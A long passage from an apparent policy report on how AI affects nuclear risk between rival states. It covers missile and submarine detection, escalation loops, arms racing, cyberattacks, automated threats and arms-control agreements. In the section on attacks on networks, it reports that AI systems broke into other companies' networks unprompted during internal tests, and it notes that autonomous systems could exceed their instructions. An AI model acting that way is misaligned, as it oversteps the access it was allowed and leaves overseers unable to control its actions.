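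The same mistake could happen wherever analysts use chatbots and their superiors trust a familiar format, but the consequences may differ more from state to state. In this case, officials could go back to the original intelligence and had the authority to stop an operation that was under way. The error might have gone further where only a few people may see the raw intelligence, or where nobody wants to tell a commander to call back the aircraft. One weakness of the American arrangements was that, according to Schuler's summary, different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies used different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for checking what AI produced. A more centralised military could impose one standard more easily, but a bad standard would then affect every unit at once.

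If the boarding had gone ahead, the Chinese government would have seen armed Americans seize one of its ships during a war. It could not have known that the cause was a chatbot's mistake about the cargo, and might not have believed Washington if it had explained.

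## How does rivalry between nuclear states change the risk?

If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship, the danger would have depended largely on China's response, which no test of the chatbot could have revealed. Some of the risk from AI similarly depends on what one state does, how the other interprets it, and how each reacts to the other. Software that tracks mobile missiles may be a serious threat to a rival with twenty of them but not to one with hundreds, and an engineer could not discover that difference by examining only the software.

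The number of pairs of nuclear states grows faster than the number of states. Two states form one pair, three form three, and nine form 36, although most of the 36 have no serious quarrel. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a shift from a nuclear order led by two powers to a more volatile one with three, as China builds up its forces.

### Finding missiles and submarines

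Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear forces or the system that commands them. To destroy a mobile missile, an attacker has to detect the launcher, recognise it, decide to strike, and hit it before it drives away. AI could speed up every step except the flight of the attacker's missile.

Chinese military researchers worry about American AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, summarises a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. In one, two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could cut American decision-making time from 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

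That figure is a forecast. Deciding faster would help the Americans hit a launcher they had already spotted, but it wouldn't help them find one. A launcher that drives off at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of π(40*t*)² square kilometres after *t* hours. If the Americans take 30 minutes to decide and their missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, that area is about 5,000 square kilometres. With a 90-second decision it is about 1,400. Even an instant decision would leave nearly 1,300 because of the missile's flight time. Launchers mostly keep to roads, though, and a drone that followed one could shrink the area much further.

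China can react to American software for finding its missile launchers without knowing whether the software works. According to Stanciuc, China has spread out its forces to protect them, built about 320 silos, and test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine in July. AI Frontiers argues that a rival's AI is harder to assess than its ships or bombs, and notes that in the 1950s Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union led in bombers and missiles. The United States could hardly prove that it cannot find China's launchers, because the proof would reveal what its sensors can do. If fear led China to put warheads on its missiles earlier in a crisis, the danger would rise whether or not the software worked.

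Submarines are harder to find, and researchers disagree about whether AI will expose them. *The Standstill Conundrum* warns that new sensors and big-data analysis may make submarines and mobile missiles vulnerable. Stupples, an engineering professor, writes that the ocean is becoming transparent to machines. The South China Morning Post reported on a Chinese study of an AI system that could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5 per cent.

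Even that figure would not make a first strike safe. If a state had ten missile submarines at sea and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one survived to retaliate would be 40 per cent. For a state with only one at sea, as Britain and France sometimes have, it would be 5 per cent. In addition, the Chinese system uses sonar buoys dropped by helicopters, so the hunters would first need to know roughly where to look. FORCE India's *The Sea Got Darker* says that no nuclear-armed state can be certain of sinking a rival's whole missile-submarine fleet in a surprise attack.

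The better evidence supports those who doubt that new technology will expose missile submarines. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Only AI applied to passive sonar, the microphones that listen for a submarine's own noise, improved detection, and the improvement was gradual. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) agrees that, for now, physics keeps submarines hard to detect. CSIS's *The Future of Submarine Second Strike and the Balance of Stability* finds that missile submarines are also getting quieter. A forecast spanning decades is uncertain when AI is changing this fast, but software cannot recover a sound that doesn't reach the microphones.

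The hunt for submarines could raise the nuclear risk even if it fails. Brookes (2026), a rear admiral, told a US commission that China is linking sensors in the air, on the surface and on the seabed, partly to protect its own missile submarines. In a conventional war, American submarines might enter those waters to sink Chinese warships. Chinese commanders who detected them could easily conclude that they were hunting the missile submarines.

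Better surveillance can also calm a crisis. The Dalian academic whom Saalman cites hoped that more reliable warning would reduce misjudgement, and watching a rival's bases could do the same. If software finds every launcher still in its garage, that is good evidence that no attack is coming. But the launchers' locations could also be used to target them, so surveillance that reassures the state doing it may alarm its rival.

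### Alerts that set off other alerts

In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe how Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression. This bias contributed to a scare in November 1983, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer. Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. An American general, Leonard Perroots, noticed the Soviet activity and chose not to raise the readiness of American forces in Europe. Raising it would have given Soviet leaders a real American alert to worry about.

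A little algebra shows why the danger depends on both sides. Suppose an error raises state A's alert by one step. State B raises its own alert by *b* steps for every step it sees A take, and A raises its alert by *a* steps for every step B takes. If nobody intervenes, A's alert eventually rises by

1 / (1 − *ab*)

steps, as long as *ab* is less than 1. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.5, the total is about 1.7 steps, so the original error has grown by only two-thirds. If *b* is 1.2, the total is 25 steps. State A has the same software, the same rules and the same error in both cases. If *ab* reaches 1, the alerts keep rising until something outside the formula stops them, such as a telephone call or a general who decides to do nothing.

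Real alert levels have a maximum, and people can notice that they are reacting to each other. AI could make this harder to notice by speeding up their reactions. Schwartz and Horowitz point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. The market recovered, but the destruction from a nuclear strike could not be undone. However, machines can act directly on each other's trades, whereas nuclear alerts normally pass through several people.

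A state would not find such a loop by testing its own system alone, because the test would have to include the rival's system. AI Frontiers notes that no state will show its rivals what its military AI can do, so the first time two such systems meet will probably be in a live crisis. Simulated rivals are a poor substitute. The Irregular Warfare Center warns that if an AI war game favours a pre-emptive strike in six out of ten runs, planners may use that figure when assessing the real threat. Their forces could then prepare for an attack based only on the simulation, and the rival would see the preparations.

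### Racing a rival

A state that expects its rival to gain an advantage from AI has a reason to put its own system into service before testing is complete, even if the rival is not actually racing. Suppose a warning model has a fault that appears on average once in every 1,000 days of use. A three-year trial has about a 67 per cent chance of exposing it, compared with about 17 per cent for a six-month trial.

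*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) drew on interviews, panels and a tabletop exercise for the US State Department. It concluded that fear of losing a first-mover advantage could drive states into a "race to the bottom" that spreads AI in nuclear systems. But participants in the exercise trusted human advisers more than AI ones. This distrust may slow the race, though the study also suggests that it could fade as people grow familiar with AI.

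Sources disagree about whether the military AI race between nuclear states has reached nuclear command. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, says that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI into both conventional forces and nuclear command. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, find that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, behind planning, intelligence analysis and office work. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 published Chinese military requests for AI proposals, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. This is weak evidence about China's nuclear forces, because a military is unlikely to advertise its most secret projects.

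The pressure on conventional forces is much better documented. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports that the Trump administration wants rapid adoption, while senior officers are more cautious. Hasty adoption in conventional forces can still affect nuclear decisions through shared intelligence reports, as Shanahan warned.

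A speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) suggests that AI in nuclear command might be most destabilising at first, while expertise is low, and less so as people learn to use it. If that is right, a race is especially harmful because it brings new systems into service before people understand them. Rivals may also learn at different speeds. A state that has learned that its own model often gives false alarms may wrongly assume that its rival's officers have learned the same about theirs.

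### Attacks on sensors and networks

A state that cannot destroy its rival's missiles might try to blind or mislead the systems that control them. Wehsener and colleagues consider intrusions into communications networks and attempts to corrupt the data that AI models use. Such attacks could lead to escalation or paralyse leaders who no longer know what to believe.

According to Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their AI unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks, without being told to, during routine internal tests. Nuclear networks should be harder to enter because they may have no internet connection, and much of the American one still uses analog equipment. But the Stuxnet attack, which Schwartz and Horowitz attribute to the United States and Israel, reached an Iranian nuclear facility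 that had no internet connection. Wehsener and colleagues also expect modernisation to create new weaknesses as software replaces older equipment.

Defenders can use AI too. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon is adding it to the cybersecurity of its nuclear command network. According to CNAS, the level of risk depends mainly on the balance between AI attack and AI defence, the role of humans, and how much a system relies on AI alone. No public evidence shows whether attack or defence is ahead inside any nuclear network.

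Intrusions are dangerous between rivals partly because the victim cannot easily tell what they are for. An intruder in a warning network may only be collecting intelligence, or preparing to switch off the radars before an attack. *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, a September 2026 Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post, reports on proposals from an American and a Chinese expert. Melanie Sisson of Brookings points out that an autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the victim might be unable to tell an accident from an order. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai describes a scenario in which a defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened.

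Finding a weakness in a rival's system can also tempt a state to exploit it. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with military officers, officials and academics, who faced a severe simulated crisis. Many players who could attack the other side's nuclear command network through a cyber weakness did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz give no figure for groups without it, so one cannot conclude from these percentages that the cyber weakness caused the launches.

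A cyberattack could also reach nuclear forces by accident. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns that the Pentagon's plan to integrate nuclear and conventional command systems creates this risk. An enemy that meant only to disrupt a conventional air campaign might damage a network that also carries nuclear orders, and American leaders might think a nuclear attack was next.

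AI-enabled deception can make leaders harder to reassure, even with genuine evidence. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, says that simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. Leaders who distrust everything on their screens are harder to fool, but they may also dismiss a real video of a rival's empty launch pads as fake.

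### Would an automated threat be more believable?

A state might automate its nuclear weapons to frighten a rival into giving way. The economist Thomas Schelling explained the idea with two climbers roped together on a mountain. Neither can believably threaten to jump, because both would die, but one can move closer to the edge until the other gives in. An automated launch system might have the same effect, because a leader could not back down at the last moment unless its designers had included a way to stop it.

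Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on three British samples. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there but did not mention nuclear weapons. In the others, he threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or elsewhere in Europe if NATO did so. Either he would order the launch himself, or an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected the missiles or aircraft. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon and said whether Britain should defy the threat.

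The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public. Everyone read the vague warning, and then about half read each of the two explicit nuclear threats. After the explicit threats, the share who thought nuclear use more likely than not if NATO defied Russia rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for defying Russia fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Automating the threat raised the estimated chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points compared with a threat that Putin would carry out himself, and the share strongly opposed to defiance rose from 11 to 20 per cent.

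The second study, run in February 2024 with about 1,060 people, dropped a sentence stating that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024 the researchers put the scenario to 117 members of the British parliament, each of whom read all three versions.

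| MPs' average answers | Vague warning | Putin decides | AI launches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chance Russia uses a nuclear weapon if defied | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying Russia, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs thought nuclear use was almost equally likely whether or not the threat was automated, yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying an automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

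In the first study, automation increased both belief in the threat and willingness to back down. In the second, it had a reliable effect only on belief, and in the third, only on willingness to back down. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz write that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down. This fairly describes the first study but oversimplifies the other two.

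They do not recommend such systems. They fear that a government could use one for aggression, for example to seize territory and deter anyone from defending it, whereas the Soviet Union built Perimeter to retaliate. In the first study, explicit threats also increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, so a threat that works once may leave the state facing a better-armed rival. Members of the public put the chance of accidental nuclear use about 13 percentage points higher when a machine was in charge. That fear could make people give in to a threat, but the machine could also cause a real accident if Russian radar mistook a passenger jet for a strike aircraft.

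#### Would other countries' leaders react the same way?

The experiments tested one threatening state and one target. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which elites and the public responded in the same direction more than 98 per cent of the time. But other research has found relatively large gaps between elites and the public on nuclear questions, as this study did on belief in the threat. Most MPs would also have no direct say in the decision. A prime minister would have secret intelligence and could consult advisers and allies.

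The explanation about voters would not carry over easily to Xi Jinping or Kim Jong Un, who don't face competitive elections. The explanation about uncertainty might, since nobody can bargain with a launch program. But an Indian government facing an automated Pakistani threat would be dealing with a neighbour, a long territorial dispute and much shorter missile flight times, so the British results can't be used to predict whether India would give way.

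Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. In reality, a government can announce an automatic system and keep a secret way to stop it. Whether its rival believes the announcement would depend on how well the rival can spy and what it thinks of the leader. The threat would work best against a rival with good intelligence, but that rival might also be the most able to disable the system.

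The experiments also don't establish that any leader would want such a machine. AI Frontiers argues that leaders would not surrender the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. Schelling's logic gives them a reason to surrender it anyway, but also a reason to only pretend they have. If two rivals both actually automated their threats, neither could back down.

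### Three rivalries compared

| Source of risk | United States and Russia | United States and China | India and Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the other side's weapons | Both have large, varied forces that would be very hard to destroy | China has fewer weapons, and its researchers fear American AI | Short flights leave launchers little time to move |
| Alerts that set off alerts | Both could launch before an enemy missile lands | China is developing that ability | Loading or moving missiles could alarm the other side |
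| Racing | Little public evidence about nuclear systems | Strong pressure, with China behind in advanced chips | Both are adding AI to their forces |
| Attacks on networks | Large networks with many possible ways in | Experts on both sides warn of AI cyber incidents | Few facilities, so one failure could matter more |

AI that speeds up targeting could be most useful between neighbours, because missile flights between them are so short. If India took 30 minutes to decide on a strike with a six-minute flight, a Pakistani launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 1,800 square kilometres when the missile arrived. With a 90-second decision, the area would be about 79 square kilometres. The faster decision shrinks the area about 23-fold, compared with less than fourfold in the example of the United States and China. India would still have to find the launcher, and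 Pakistan stores most of its warheads separately, so a strike on launchers alone might not destroy the warheads.

Kimball writes that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during the 2025 war with Pakistan. He mentions this while discussing AI-assisted targeting, but doesn't identify the site or present evidence that AI chose it. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, but it now has more reason to worry about its storage sites and to move weapons out of them early in the next crisis. India could then mistake this for preparation to attack.

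Between the United States and Russia, interacting alerts are probably the greater danger, because both can launch on warning and neither could expect to disarm the other, even with much better surveillance. Russia is developing nuclear-powered cruise missiles and underwater drones to get around missile defences, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. A state that already sees a need for such weapons may react strongly to any claim that AI can find or stop its older ones.

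AI is more likely to change the relationship between the United States and China than that between any other nuclear rivals. Chinese researchers take the prospect of a disarming strike seriously because China's arsenal is relatively small, yet it is large enough that its growth worries Washington. China's move towards launch on warning may reduce its fear of losing its whole arsenal in a first strike, but it also raises the chance that American actions will set off a false alarm that could lead to a launch.

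### Third parties

In 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the report was fictitious, and the exchange went no further. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, uses this case to introduce catalytic war, in which a third party provokes a nuclear war between two others. During the Cold War, people mainly feared that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, but this never happened.

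Johnson thinks AI makes it more plausible. A state or armed group could flood a crisis with false information when leaders are under pressure to judge quickly, or could attack a warning system without owning any nuclear weapons. Most armed groups could not carry out such an attack today, but Johnson expects AI to make it easier. The false report of 2016 did not need AI. According to AI Frontiers, American and Pakistani leaders have since reacted to AI-generated images online and helped to spread them.

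A tweet is much less serious than a launch order, and a government that suspects a trick can check with its rival or wait. Israel and Pakistan were not fighting in 2016, so waiting did them no harm. Rivals already at war are less likely to wait, and each would naturally blame the other for a failed satellite or a corrupted radar feed. A third party trying to provoke a launch would therefore be most likely to succeed between states that already expected an attack from each other.

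A third party could raise the risk between rivals without wanting to start a war. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes MizarVision, a Chinese company that claims to have located American weapons in the Middle East before the war with Iran, and to track American medium-range missiles in the Asia-Pacific "in real time". These are the company's claims about its own product, and it does not say who its customers are. If the claims are even partly true, a state with few satellites of its own could buy information about a rival's missiles. The rival might not know about the purchase, and could badly underestimate how exposed its forces were.

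Rivalries also affect one another. If American surveillance leads China to build more missiles or keep more of them ready, India has to consider those missiles too. India might respond with more weapons of its own, which Pakistan would see as a threat. Pakistan could then load its missiles earlier in a crisis, partly because of American software that was never used to watch Pakistan.

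## What can states do together, and what can one do alone?

If American software that never monitored Pakistan can lead Pakistan to load its missiles earlier, a safer system in one country might also protect people in another. Rautenbach relied on this idea when limiting the research to four states, arguing that one state acting alone can still improve safety for everyone. Many safety measures do this, but those that also make the state better at destroying its rival's weapons may not. The benefit is also smaller when the rival cannot see the change.

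### Acting alone

Suppose two rivals each have a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of launching by mistake. The chance that either does is about 2 in 10,000. If one halves its chance by cutting false alarms, the total falls to about 1.5 in 10,000. The rival benefits too, even if it never hears about the change. These figures are invented, but the reasoning holds for any pair of nuclear states, because a mistaken launch would be a disaster for both.

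Fail-safe reviews can help. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes them as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) says that reviews covering AI should check whether anyone could corrupt its data or outputs, whether responsibility is clear, and whether people can interrupt an automated process.

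The United States held a fail-safe review in the early 1990s. In 1994 the Pentagon decided to put locks or coded controls on all its nuclear weapons systems by 1997, including submarines, whose crews could until then fire without a code from outside. These controls made Russia a little safer without any action on Russia's part.

Any of the nine states could hold such a review and keep the findings private, so even Israel could hold one without acknowledging its weapons. But the reviewers would have to see secret systems and tell powerful people that those systems were faulty, which is difficult anywhere and may be impossible in North Korea. They would also need to ask different questions in different countries. In the United States, they might trace how AI outside the nuclear system influences a warning. In Pakistan, they might ask whether a model that works while warheads are in storage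 still works once missile batteries are moving.

Slower launch procedures also reduce the risk of acting on a false alarm, and sometimes a rival copies them. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, along with some missiles that were due for retirement. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The Soviet Union could check part of what Bush had promised, because satellites can photograph bombers on an airfield. A new instruction telling officers to wait for a second sensor would also prevent mistakes, but it would give a rival no reason to relax, because satellites could not detect it.

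The drawbacks of slowing down depend on a state's forces. Britain's patrolling submarine is already at several days' notice to fire, so Britain would lose almost nothing. A state with most of its missiles in silos might worry that a rival would see it as easier to disarm. It might also put its missiles back on alert in a crisis, and the rival could think it was preparing to attack.

Rautenbach's claim is weakest for software with two uses. A program that reads satellite images more accurately could reduce false alarms, but it could also find a rival's mobile launchers. In the invented example, if the program halves its owner's chance of a mistaken launch but the rival responds by putting its forces on higher alert, doubling its own chance, the total rises from 2 to 2.5 in 10,000. The program makes the two states safer overall only if the rival's chance rises by less than half.

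The same American program would probably alarm China more than Russia, because China's arsenal is smaller. The United States could keep the program away from the officers who choose targets, but China could not confirm that it had.

### Can anyone check a promise about software?

Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that states should not count on agreements to limit AI in their nuclear forces. In past arms control, satellites could detect a state building silos or submarines and testing missiles, but AI development takes place indoors and mainly for civilian purposes. Inspectors inside the building would learn little, because they would have to read the code actually running on the computers, and a determined owner could disguise its purpose. Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command, or in any other military use, would be "fundamentally unverifiable".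 A state that signed one might also give up useful abilities while its rival secretly kept them.

A simple rule shows which promises this argument threatens. A state has reason to keep a promise when

*s* + *dF* > *m*,

where *s* is the safety it gains by keeping the promise, *m* is the military advantage it gives up, *d* is the chance that a rival would detect cheating, and *F* is the cost to the state if that happens. Lin's argument is that *d* is close to zero. The state will then keep the promise only if *s* is greater than *m*.

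For a promise never to let a machine decide on a launch, *s* is large because the machine could start a war by mistake, and *m* is small for a state that expects its leaders and forces to survive an attack. Such a state would keep the promise even if nobody could check. For a promise not to use AI to hunt submarines, *m* could be large, and *s* comes only from keeping the rival calm. Lin's main concern in this part of the article is AI that helps destroy an opponent's forces, and the argument is strongest for that use of AI.

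It is weaker against promises that each state has its own reasons to keep, but those promises are not entirely secure either. A government that overrates its software will underestimate *s*, and one that fears falling behind in a race will overestimate *m*. North Korea, which has reason to fear losing its leader and its communications at the same time, might see a real advantage in automatic retaliation.

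States could also limit the weapons instead of the software. If a state keeps its warheads in a separate building from its missiles, a faulty warning model cannot cause a launch within minutes. Inspectors have some experience with similar checks. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, each side's inspectors counted warheads on a sample of the other's missiles. The inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed, so this method also depends on political relations. But limiting the weapons fits Lin's own principle that nobody should judge AI in nuclear command apart from the forces it serves.

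Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) is more optimistic than Lin, arguing that agreements about AI in nuclear forces may be easier to reach than many other agreements about AI or nuclear weapons. Military organisations absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement would not go out of date as fast as the models do. Because AI comes from commercial companies, some testing standards are already public, and diplomats could refer to them without revealing secret programmes. These points make an agreement easier to write, but they do not answer Lin's objection that a rival could not check it.

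A state's own institutions can sometimes check systems that a rival cannot. According to *Firebreaks*, the European Leadership Network's description of a research project on AI in nuclear operations, the US Congress stated in 2024 that AI must not compromise the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions. American legislators and auditors can ask to see secret systems, as GAO did at NORAD. Their published findings might somewhat reassure an opponent, but few other nuclear states have such open oversight.

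In July 2026 an assembly of Nobel laureates and others in Rome called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. The treaty's supporters would need to define "reckless" and answer Lin. The European Leadership Network suggests starting with confidence-building measures while governments negotiate. These measures, such as notifications and hotlines, make states less likely to misread one another. Many work without inspections, because each side can see whether a notice arrives or someone answers the telephone.

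### What governments have agreed

| Date | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | US, UK, France | Human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| September 2024 | About 60 states, without China or Russia | The same commitment, in a wider document on military AI |
| November 2024 | US, China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
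| Late 2025 | UN General Assembly | Resolution on AI in nuclear command; the US and Russia voted against |
| May 2026 | Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | No agreed document |
| September 2026 | US, China | A channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications |
| November 2026 | US, China | Human involvement in major military actions, according to the US treasury secretary |
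| November 2026 | US, China, Russia | A dialogue on nuclear risks, with no date |

The most detailed wording comes from three allies that do not aim nuclear weapons at one another. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* shows that almost the same wording appeared in the 2024 "Blueprint for Action" from the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. The United States endorsed the blueprint, but China, which attended the summit in Seoul, did not. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not.

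The November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping was the first such commitment to human control between rivals, but it does not cover the warning and analysis that lead to a decision. The European Leadership Network points out that the statement did not define how human control should work. At a minimum, it says, leaders must know which assessments AI produced, be able to question them, and have the authority and time to ignore them. Any state could label the assessments AI produced, but how much time its leaders have depends partly on where its enemies are.

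The General Assembly's late-2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications passed by a large majority. But such resolutions are not binding, and Russia and the United States, which have the most nuclear weapons, voted against it. Their votes do not prove that they want machines to make launch decisions. The United States had already promised to keep a human in the loop. A government may accept a principle and still object to the wording, or to states without nuclear weapons setting terms for those that have them.

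The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could not agree on a document at their 2026 review conference either, for reasons that had little to do with AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026), the conference president withheld the final text because of disagreements over Iran's nuclear programme and the American and Israeli war on Iran. It was the third review conference in a row to end without agreement. A proposal on AI that everyone supported could fail too if it depended on agreement about everything else.

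#### The five recognised nuclear-weapon states

Officials from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France met in New York in the week of 5 October 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) attributes its account of the talks to diplomats who spoke anonymously. When the article appeared in November, none of the five governments had publicly described the content or results. France, which chairs the group, had said in April that it would urge the others to discuss strategic stability, nuclear testing, the production of nuclear material and measures to reduce strategic risks. France did not name AI, although AI could come under strategic risks.

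The group's record suggests slow progress. Its last joint statement dates from 2022, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* reports that Russia, and to a lesser extent China, have resisted new measures to reduce risk, although both have recently been willing to discuss particular tools. Each state mostly gives formal presentations on its nuclear doctrine, which reveal little about how the others might misunderstand it. The five would learn more from an exercise in which each described how it would react to the same ambiguous AI warning.

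Even a successful agreement among the five would cover only 10 of the 36 pairs of nuclear states. The pairs left out would include India and Pakistan, and the United States and North Korea.

#### The 2026 summits

China and the United States made more progress in direct talks. In May 2026 Xi and Donald Trump agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Shortly before that meeting, CNAS (2026) had urged Trump to go further and move discussions of AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts. In September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). "AI-related incidents" could easily cover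 a chatbot's false report about a ship's cargo, but it is less clear that either side would use the channel to admit to a fault in a nuclear warning centre.

The latest understanding followed a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He also describes the agreement as covering "any military decisions", which is much broader. The difference would matter to anyone applying the agreement, and this is one side's spoken account. Human involvement is also a low standard. People took part at every stage of the American operation against the Chinese ship, and the false report still nearly led to a boarding.

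On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration. They repeated that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no time frame and made no arms control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. If the dialogue takes place, it could bring China into discussions that have mostly been between the United States and Russia.

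### Would a measure made for one pair suit another?

The Firebreaks project, a joint effort by the Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network, aims to answer much the same question by producing a menu of specific policies for limiting the risks of AI in nuclear operations. The researchers plan to test these policies in the American setting first, partly through tabletop exercises, and then ask experts on other nuclear states whether they would work there. Starting with the American system makes sense because it is the best documented, but this approach might miss policies that would suit Pakistan and not the United States.

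Wehsener and colleagues sort confidence-building measures for AI into promises to limit its use, shared standards, education, and better communications. Most of the existing measures between the three main pairs of rivals belong to the communications group.

| Measure | US and Russia | US and China | India and Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Since 1963 | Since 1998; a defence line since 2008 | Between the armies' operations chiefs since 1971 |
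| Notice of missile tests | Since 1988, for long-range ballistic missiles | No standing agreement | Since 2005, for ballistic missiles |
| Shared AI definitions | None known | Experts' glossary, 2024 | None known |

#### Hotlines

Washington and Moscow could in principle talk while a missile launched from one country's territory at the other was still in the air. Between India and Pakistan, where flight times are about six minutes, a call would probably come too late. A hotline is more useful there for correcting mistakes that last for hours or days, such as the belief that an exercise is preparation for an invasion. The two countries' military operations chiefs used their hotline to arrange the ceasefire of May 2025.

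Installing a hotline does not ensure that anyone will use it. After India's stray missile landed in Pakistan in March 2022, Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. The European Leadership Network recommends testing hotlines regularly and including AI incidents in the procedures for using them. India and Pakistan could extend their existing hotline between army officers to cover AI incidents. For the United States and China, an agreement that someone will always answer may matter more.

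An AI incident also poses a problem that older hotline procedures did not have to solve, because the caller may not know why a model failed and might only be able to say that an alert was a mistake. The other side would have to decide whether to believe this, perhaps while its own software indicated the opposite.

#### Launch notifications

A launch notification gives the other side information that its sensors cannot supply. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a research rocket from Norway that looked like it might be a submarine-launched missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but the notice had not reached the operators. An AI warning model could fail in the same way if nobody entered the notice into its data. Any agreement on launches should therefore include a test of whether notices reach the officers on duty and their software.

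The United States and Russia could extend their agreement more easily than the United States and China could copy it, because they have decades of practice. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under the 1988 agreement. China has had a notification agreement with Russia since 2009 and gave the United States advance notice of a missile test over the Pacific in September 2024, so it does not object to notifications in principle. A standing agreement with the United States would become more valuable as China moves towards launch on warning, since either side might otherwise mistake a test for an attack.

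India and Pakistan's agreement to give advance notice of missile tests covers ballistic missiles but not cruise missiles such as the BrahMos. Extending it to cruise missiles would help with tests, but India could not have given notice of its accidental launch in 2022. For accidents, the two countries need to promise to call each other at once. Each would also need to know quickly that it had fired something, and monitoring software could reasonably do that job.

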